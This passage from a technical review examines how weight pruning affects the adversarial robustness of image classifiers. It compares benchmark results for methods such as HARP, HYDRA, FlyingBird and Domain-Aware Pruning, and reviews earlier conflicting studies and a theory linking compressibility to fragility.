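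The same results help explain why the window is narrow. Between budgets of 0 and 8/255, HARP's accuracy falls by 37 to 39 points, compared with 31 to 34 for FlyingBird. If both fell in straight lines, FlyingBird would overtake HARP between 5/255 and 7.5/255 in the four settings where it leads. This is only a rough estimate, because real curves bend. FlyingBird's lead at 8/255 over the better of the other two methods is only 0.1 to 1.9 points, so another training run could easily move the edges of the window.

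HYDRA's lead at large budgets is more surprising because, at 99% sparsity, it trails HARP by more than six points at 8/255. HARP's robust accuracy must therefore fall much faster beyond that budget. A lead matters less once all three networks misclassify most images. At 128/255, an attack can turn every image the same grey, so the network must give the same answer for all of them and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 10%. Robust accuracy above 10% at that budget would prove that the attack had failed, a check that a test at 8/255 can't provide.

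The crossings may have more to do with training than with pruning. For instance, changing the weight on TRADES's robustness term could change a curve's slope without changing the mask. The benchmark's HARP networks also have oddly high clean accuracy, which would help them at small budgets regardless of which weights HARP kept. Curves for the dense models, and for networks all trained with the same recipe, would help separate the effects of training and pruning. Running AutoAttack at 4/255 and 16/255 would show whether the methods' ranking depends on the HO-FMN attack.

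For now, the benchmark better supports the claim that FlyingBird is slightly ahead at 8/255 than the claim that it is the most robust method. The seven methods that rank below it at 8/255 could also rank differently at other perturbation sizes. The online benchmark has more curves, according to Piras (2025), the survey's journal version.

### Which images does pruning lose?

Minimum distances can also show which images are most likely to be classified differently after a network is pruned. Piras and colleagues (2023) compared each of the twelve pruned networks with its dense model on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They sorted the images into four groups: kept (both networks right), lost (only the dense one right), gained (only the pruned one right) and wrong in both. They then used FMN to measure each image's distance to the dense model's decision boundary.

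They summarised the results with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen lost image is closer to the boundary than a randomly chosen kept one. A value of 0.5 means distance doesn't help tell the groups apart, and 1 means every lost image is closer than every kept one. If two lost images have distances of 1 and 4, and three kept images have distances of 3, 6 and 9, the lost image is closer in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

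| Method | Network | Sparsity | Lost | Gained | AUC, lost and kept | AUC, gained and wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC | ResNet34 | 90% | 3.43% | 2.65% | 0.941 | 0.679 |
| ATMC | ResNet34 | 95% | 4.44% | 3.01% | 0.927 | 0.665 |
| ATMC | ResNet18 | 90% | 3.63% | 4.54% | 0.908 | 0.659 |
| ATMC | ResNet18 | 95% | 3.90% | 4.45% | 0.894 | 0.639 |
| RADMM | ResNet18 | 90% | 3.71% | 5.04% | 0.896 | 0.669 |
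| RADMM | ResNet18 | 95% | 4.53% | 4.58% | 0.894 | 0.662 |
| RADMM | VGG16 | 90% | 4.24% | 4.29% | 0.912 | 0.691 |
| RADMM | VGG16 | 95% | 5.98% | 4.00% | 0.914 | 0.676 |
| HYDRA | WRN-28-4 | 90% | 3.17% | 1.51% | 0.955 | 0.768 |
| HYDRA | WRN-28-4 | 95% | 3.89% | 1.21% | 0.952 | 0.782 |
| HYDRA | VGG16 | 90% | 3.60% | 1.43% | 0.951 | 0.796 |
| HYDRA | VGG16 | 95% | 4.91% | 1.08% | 0.944 | 0.713 |

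For every network, lost images tended to be closer to the boundary than kept ones, with AUCs from 0.894 to 0.955. Chance can't plausibly explain this, as the largest p-value across the 24 comparisons was $5 \times 10^{-14}$.

Distance was a weaker predictor of which of a dense model's errors pruning would correct. For these images, FMN measured how far the image was from leaving the wrong class the dense model had chosen. With ten classes, an image can move from one wrong class to another, which may be why these AUCs are lower.

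Average accuracy can also hide changes in which images a network classifies correctly. When RADMM removed 90% of VGG16's weights, clean accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, or five images. But the pruned network misclassified 424 images that the dense model had classified correctly, and correctly classified 429 that the dense model had misclassified.

This analysis covers only unmodified images. The kept and gained groups together make up the pruned network's clean accuracy, so they don't show which images lose their robustness. An image stops being robust at 8/255 when its distance to the boundary drops below 8/255. The images most at risk may therefore be those with distances just above 8/255, which are some way from the boundary. Measuring distances for both the dense and the pruned network would test this.

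Piras and colleagues suggest that pruning shifts the boundary slightly and so affects the images beside it. That is plausible, but any small change to a network should affect those images first, and the study has no control such as fine-tuning without pruning. Another possible cause is that some images are hard to classify. Piras and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hooker and colleagues, which found that the images most affected by compression were mostly rare or atypical. Such images might lie near the boundary and also be the first that a smaller network gets wrong.

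The 2023 study proposes weighting training images by their distance to the boundary, but doesn't test the idea. A high AUC is weak support for it, because lost images are rare. HYDRA's WRN-28-4 at 90% sparsity lost 317 images and kept 8,218. A distance threshold that picked out 90% of the lost images and only 10% of the kept ones would select about 285 lost images and 822 kept ones, so roughly three quarters of the extra weight would go to images the pruned network gets right anyway. Extra weight on the lost images might not help either, if the pruned network is too small to fit them without losing others. To test the weighting, researchers could prune the same dense model with and without it, fine-tune both networks for the same number of epochs, and compare their clean accuracy and robustness curves.

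## Does pruning by itself make a network more robust?

Whether pruning makes a network more robust depends on what the pruned network is compared with. In Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the pruned network was 11.3 points less robust than the wide network it came from but 3.6 points more robust than a small network of the same size, and a paper could present either figure as the effect of pruning.

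Studies also differ in whether they compare pruned and dense networks after ordinary or adversarial training. An ordinarily trained network has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, so studies of ordinary networks test whether pruning creates any. An adversarially trained network already has some, which pruning could reduce.

### Why the early studies disagree

*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviewed eight studies of pruning and found that their results conflicted. Guo and colleagues (2018) and Jordao and Pedrini (2021) reported that pruning made networks more robust, while Wang and colleagues (2018) and Gui and colleagues reported that it could make them less robust.

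Part of the disagreement comes from the attacks. Neither of the two studies that found pruning helps used PGD. Wang and colleagues did, and neither their pruned nor their dense networks withstood it after ordinary training. A weaker attack can show differences between networks that would all fail under a stronger one. But the choice of attack can't explain why Wang and colleagues found pruned networks less robust under the single-step attack FGSM, while Guo and colleagues found them more robust.

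Retraining may explain more of the robustness gain than pruning itself. Both studies that found a gain retrained their networks after pruning, and Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that skipping this step strongly weakens robustness. Retraining also gives the pruned network extra epochs that the dense network may not have had.

The studies also used different baselines. Gui and colleagues studied the effect of compressing a network without regard to its robustness, and their baselines included adversarially trained networks. Guo and colleagues, like Jordao and Pedrini, used only ordinary training, so all of these results can be correct. The review blurs this difference when it concludes that pruning may preserve or improve robustness, especially compared with small networks of equal size. A pruned network can be more robust than a small network of the same size and still be less robust than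 it was before pruning.

Guo and colleagues tested small networks on MNIST and larger ones on CIFAR-10. Sparse networks were more robust than dense ones up to some level of sparsity, beyond which their robustness fell. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, object that this study used only one perturbation budget and one pruning method.

In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) deleted filters, whole layers or both, then fine-tuned the networks on unmodified images for 200 epochs. After ResNet56 lost 10% of its filters, its CIFAR-10 accuracy under the FGSM attack at 8/255 rose from 21.60% to 25.28%. The best of five pruning criteria gained 4.29 points. On VGG16, deleting filters lowered accuracy under FGSM by 2.21 points.

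They also trained the pruned ResNet56 architecture from scratch. It gained 3.64 or 1.64 points over the dense network, depending on how long they trained it. The larger gain almost equals the 3.68 points from pruning and fine-tuning, so the inherited weights seem to have contributed little. Changing the training length also made a two-point difference, which is more than half of the gain they credit to pruning.

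In another test, they deleted one filter at a time without retraining. For 80% of the filters, accuracy under FGSM rose while clean accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point. They counted any rise, however small, so this mostly shows that a slight change to a network can easily shift an FGSM result.

### Pruning after ordinary training

Merkle and colleagues ran a much broader test. They trained four networks on unmodified images and pruned them with nine methods. The methods removed single weights, small blocks of weights (kernels) or whole filters, chosen at random, by magnitude within each layer, or by magnitude across the whole network. The researchers repeatedly removed half of the remaining weights and retrained the network, until one weight in 64 was left.

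The experiments tested every network against attacks under three norms, with four budgets each. The L0 norm counts how many pixels changed, and the L2 norm measures the overall length of the change. The L-infinity attack was PGD with 40 steps, at budgets small enough that the dense network still classified some images correctly.

The table gives their results for a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after magnitude pruning of individual weights across the whole network. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

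| Sparsity | Clean | L0 attack, budget 70 | L2 attack, budget 20 | PGD, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.57 | 47.66 | 34.45 | 55.23 | 34.77 |
| 50% | 86.21 | 48.44 | 34.30 | 56.88 | 37.73 |
| 75% | 86.58 | 46.17 | 32.73 | 56.25 | 34.69 |
| 87.5% | 86.82 | 38.67 | 30.86 | 52.42 | 25.78 |
| 93.75% | 86.01 | 25.08 | 23.59 | 42.81 | 15.78 |

At 93.75% sparsity, clean accuracy was slightly higher than the dense network's, but accuracy under PGD at 1/255 had fallen by more than half, a loss that testing only clean accuracy would have missed.

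The gains at 50% sparsity are less certain. Merkle and colleagues call this level a sweet spot, but they tested the ResNet18 on only 256 images. At 35% accuracy, the standard error for one network on that many images is about 3 points, as large as the gain at 1/255. They reduced the error by averaging over five training runs and using the same images throughout, but they don't report the spread between runs. The pruned networks also had an extra round of training. The 19-point loss at 93.75% sparsity is far too large for either problem to explain.

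Under the L2 attack, by contrast, some networks pruned by deleting filters stayed more robust than the dense network even at high sparsity, although their clean accuracy fell. Merkle and colleagues have no firm explanation. They assumed that pruning doesn't obstruct gradients, so they didn't run a gradient-free attack. Such an attack could have shown whether the networks had become more robust or the L2 attack had failed.

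Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, concluded that pruning leaves robustness almost unchanged. They deleted 10% to 50% of the filters from four ordinarily trained networks and used seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But they computed the adversarial images on each dense network and reused them on its pruned versions, so they never attacked the pruned networks directly.

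Transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. In Jordao and Pedrini's experiment, the pruned ResNet56 classified 32.73% of images correctly when FGSM targeted the dense network, but only 25.28% when it targeted the pruned network itself.

Vora and colleagues used attack settings that make it hard to see a difference between dense and pruned networks. They list a PGD budget of 0.3, which is about 77/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual budget. On CIFAR-10, all four dense networks scored between 7% and 8% under PGD, below the 10% expected from random guessing, so their pruned versions could hardly do much worse. The Carlini–Wagner attack was too weak. It ran for only ten iterations and left the dense networks with 67% to 72% accuracy, compared with 78% to 83% on unmodified images.

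The study shows that pruning offers little protection against an attacker who uses a publicly available dense network to prepare strongly altered images. This threat is realistic because many people prune public models. However, the result is weak evidence about how robust the pruned networks are to an attacker who has access to them.

### The Domain-Aware Pruning result

A much larger gain appears in Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, published in August 2026. Their main aim is domain generalisation, in which a network learns from several kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and must then classify a kind it has never seen. They freeze the weights of an ordinarily trained ResNet50 and learn which ones to keep. A weight is more likely to stay if the different kinds of image, or domains, would all move it in the same direction during training:

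$$S[w] = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{m<n}\mathrm{sign}(g_m[w])\,\mathrm{sign}(g_n[w])$$

Here $K$ is the number of training domains and $g_m[w]$ is the gradient for weight $w$ in domain $m$. If the gradients in three domains all point in the same direction, the score is −1, which favours keeping the weight. If one of the three points the other way, one pair matches and two pairs don't, so the score is 1/3, which favours deleting the weight.

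The next table compares the dense network with an 80%-sparse version on PACS, a dataset with seven classes and four domains. "Source" means the domains used in training, and "unseen" means the domain left out.

| PGD budget | Dense, source | Sparse, source | Dense, unseen | Sparse, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.98 | 96.19 | 84.37 | 85.20 |
| 0.5/255 | 81.04 | 91.37 | 61.67 | 75.87 |
| 1/255 | 64.98 | 84.98 | 46.12 | 65.00 |
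| 2/255 | 35.52 | 69.32 | 24.38 | 46.24 |
| 4/255 | 15.67 | 40.67 | 11.69 | 21.85 |
| 8/255 | 5.66 | 12.41 | 4.44 | 4.06 |

The sparse network did about as well at 2/255 as the dense one did at 1/255, and about as well at 4/255 as the dense one did at 2/255. Pruning seems to have roughly doubled the change that PGD needs to fool the network. The sparse network also did better under PGD on OfficeHome, a dataset with 65 classes. It led by 15 points on source images at 2/255, although its clean accuracy there was 3.7 points lower.

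This comparison used neither AutoAttack nor adversarial training. PGD took five steps at the two smallest budgets and ten at the others. PGD clearly works on the sparse network, since it cuts accuracy to 12.41% or less at 8/255. The network would probably still have classified images with vanished gradients correctly at that budget, so vanished gradients are unlikely to explain most of the 34-point lead at 2/255. A stronger attack could still narrow that lead.

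At 8/255, both networks fail on nearly all images, and the sparse one does slightly worse on the unseen domain. Adversarially trained networks with 90% of their weights removed often keep more than 40% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget, although those results are on CIFAR-10, whose images are easier. Domain-Aware Pruning is therefore not a substitute for adversarial training.

At 8/255, the dense network in the same paper classified 65.12% of source images correctly under FGSM but only 5.66% under PGD. Because accuracy can differ by almost 60 points between attacks, the early studies' gains of three or four points under FGSM are very weak evidence of worst-case robustness.

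Even if the sparse network keeps its lead under AutoAttack, sparsity may not be the cause. The search for the mask runs for up to 100,000 steps and adds random noise to the choice of weights, and the dense network has no such training stage. Sazdar and colleagues suggest that attacks could exploit the deleted weights, but they acknowledge that disagreement between domains is not the same as sensitivity to attacks. They ran their method without the domain score, which is the right control, but reported only its accuracy on unseen domains. Attacking those networks would show whether the score affects robustness. Running the same noisy search without deleting weights would test the effect of sparsity.

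The result also conflicts with Merkle and colleagues' test. At 1/255, their ResNet18 showed no gain at 75% sparsity and lost 9 points at 87.5%, whereas the network from Domain-Aware Pruning gained 19 to 20 points at 80%. The two studies used different data, networks, pruning rules and numbers of attack steps, so the cause of the conflict is unclear. Still, ordinary training followed by pruning doesn't reliably produce such a gain.

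### Why a network that is easy to prune may be fragile

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, offer a theory of why sparsity might do harm. It concerns compressibility, meaning how well a few large parts of a network can stand in for the whole. Let $\theta$ be a list of sizes, for example of a layer's neurons, and let $\theta_k$ keep only the $k$ largest and set the rest to zero. The list is compressible to the degree that

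$$\frac{\|\theta-\theta_k\|_q}{\|\theta\|_q} \le \epsilon$$

holds for a small $k$ and a small $\epsilon$, where $q$ selects the norm. If four neurons have sizes 8, 1, 1 and 0, keeping only the largest loses 2 out of 10, so $\epsilon$ is 0.2 for $k=1$ and $q=1$.

The proposed mechanism is that concentrating the same total weight in fewer neurons makes those neurons more sensitive. For example, a layer with four neurons and four inputs, in which all 16 weights are 1, has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of 4. An attack that changes every input by 0.1 can change each neuron's sum by at most 0.4. If one neuron instead has four weights of 2 and the others have only zeros, the norm is still 4 and the three zero-weight neurons can be removed without loss, but the same attack can change the remaining neuron's sum by 0.8.

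For a layer of width $h$ with weight matrix $W$, Barsbey and colleagues prove that

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\epsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_r}+h\epsilon_r}{k_\nu}\,\|W\|_F$$

The left-hand side is the largest sum of absolute weights in any neuron, which is 4 and then 8 in the example. On the right, $k_\nu$ is the number of dominant neurons, $\epsilon_\nu$ is the share of the total size that lies outside them, and $\beta_\nu$ measures how unequal they are. Similarly, $k_r$ and $\epsilon_r$ describe how concentrated the weights are within each neuron. The bound rises as the number of dominant neurons falls. A similar bound for the L2 norm covers layers that are easy to approximate with smaller matrices because a few directions dominate.

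The product of the bounds for all layers, corrected for how well the layers' sensitive directions line up, is an upper limit on how much an attack can raise the network's loss. A high limit therefore means the network may be fragile, but doesn't prove it. The proof assumes fully connected layers of equal width without bias terms, equal compressibility in every layer and, for the final step, only two classes.

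Concentrating weight in fewer neurons raises the bound, but concentrating it in fewer weights within each neuron lowers it, because $k_r$ is in the numerator. In the example, replacing the four weights of 2 with a single weight of 4 keeps the Frobenius norm at 4 but brings the largest change back down to 0.4. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect unstructured pruning, which most methods in the 2024 benchmark use, to harm robustness in the L-infinity norm.

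The theory is also about networks that are easy to prune, not the act of pruning. Deleting a neuron can't increase the largest sum of absolute weights in a layer. The danger arises when training concentrates most of the weight in a few neurons before pruning, or when fine-tuning does so afterwards.

The experiments mostly follow this logic by comparing unpruned networks that differ in compressibility. Barsbey and colleagues added training penalties that favour fewer dominant neurons or directions, then attacked the resulting networks with APGD, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. In a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on MNIST, with the Frobenius norm held constant, stronger penalties lowered robust accuracy. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant directions, as the theory predicts. On networks with two hidden layers, the theoretical limit correlated at 0.947 with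 the measured gap between adversarial and ordinary loss.

Robust accuracy also fell as compressibility rose in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and in transformers. The effect persisted under adversarial training at 8/255, although only half the images in each training batch were attacked. More compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many images. Making all the weights larger lowered robustness to ordinary attacks but did not increase vulnerability to universal perturbations.

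They then pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18s, one with the penalty and one without. Before pruning, the penalised network was less accurate than the other on both clean and attacked images, but it kept much more of its accuracy when they deleted many filters. Training a network to survive pruning therefore reduced its robustness at the start, but by less than it preserved under heavy pruning.

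Two changes based on the theory reduced the damage. One deleted filters until every layer reached the same $\epsilon$, which removes different shares from different layers. The other kept the largest filters similar in size during training. The first change adds evidence from filter pruning that unequal layer-wise sparsity helps.

### Pruning after adversarial training

The 2024 benchmark is the best evidence on whether removing most of an adversarially trained network's weights makes it more robust. It compared dense networks with versions that had 90% to 99% of their individual weights removed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was HYDRA's VGG16 at 90% sparsity.

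Small gains at lower sparsity are more plausible. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that a wide network trained with PGD became slightly more accurate and more robust after pruning removed less than half of its weights. At 80% to 94% sparsity, it was still more robust than the dense network but less accurate on unmodified images. That result is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that robustness drops before accuracy on unmodified images does. Wang and colleagues never published the study because its experimental evidence was too weak.

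Liao and colleagues (2022) also reported that sparse networks could beat dense ones under adversarial training, but they tested only with PGD. Sparsity could help by limiting how closely a network fits its training images, which is how Chen and colleagues explain their gains. If so, stopping the dense network's training earlier might bring a similar gain without pruning.

### Pruned networks against small ones

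The claim that pruning beats training a small network from scratch has better support, at least for adversarial training. Ye et al. and Sehwag et al. both found pruned networks much more robust than small networks of comparable size. Ye et al. removed whole filters, so their pruned and small networks had the same shape and differed only in how they got their weights.

They also gave the small network the large network's initial weights, as the lottery ticket hypothesis suggests, but it still could not achieve both accuracy and robustness. Liao and colleagues achieved both with inherited initial weights, but Pavlitska and colleagues point out that Liao's group had deleted individual weights over several rounds instead of filters. Such a sparse network keeps the width of the original, which may make it easier to train than a narrow one.

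FlyingBird's high rank in the benchmark supports this explanation, because that method never trains a dense network. A robust sparse network evidently doesn't have to take its weights from a trained dense one. Its robustness may depend instead on being able to select connections from a large network.

The pruned networks' lead could still come partly from longer training, unless the small network trains for as many epochs as dense training, pruning and fine-tuning combined.
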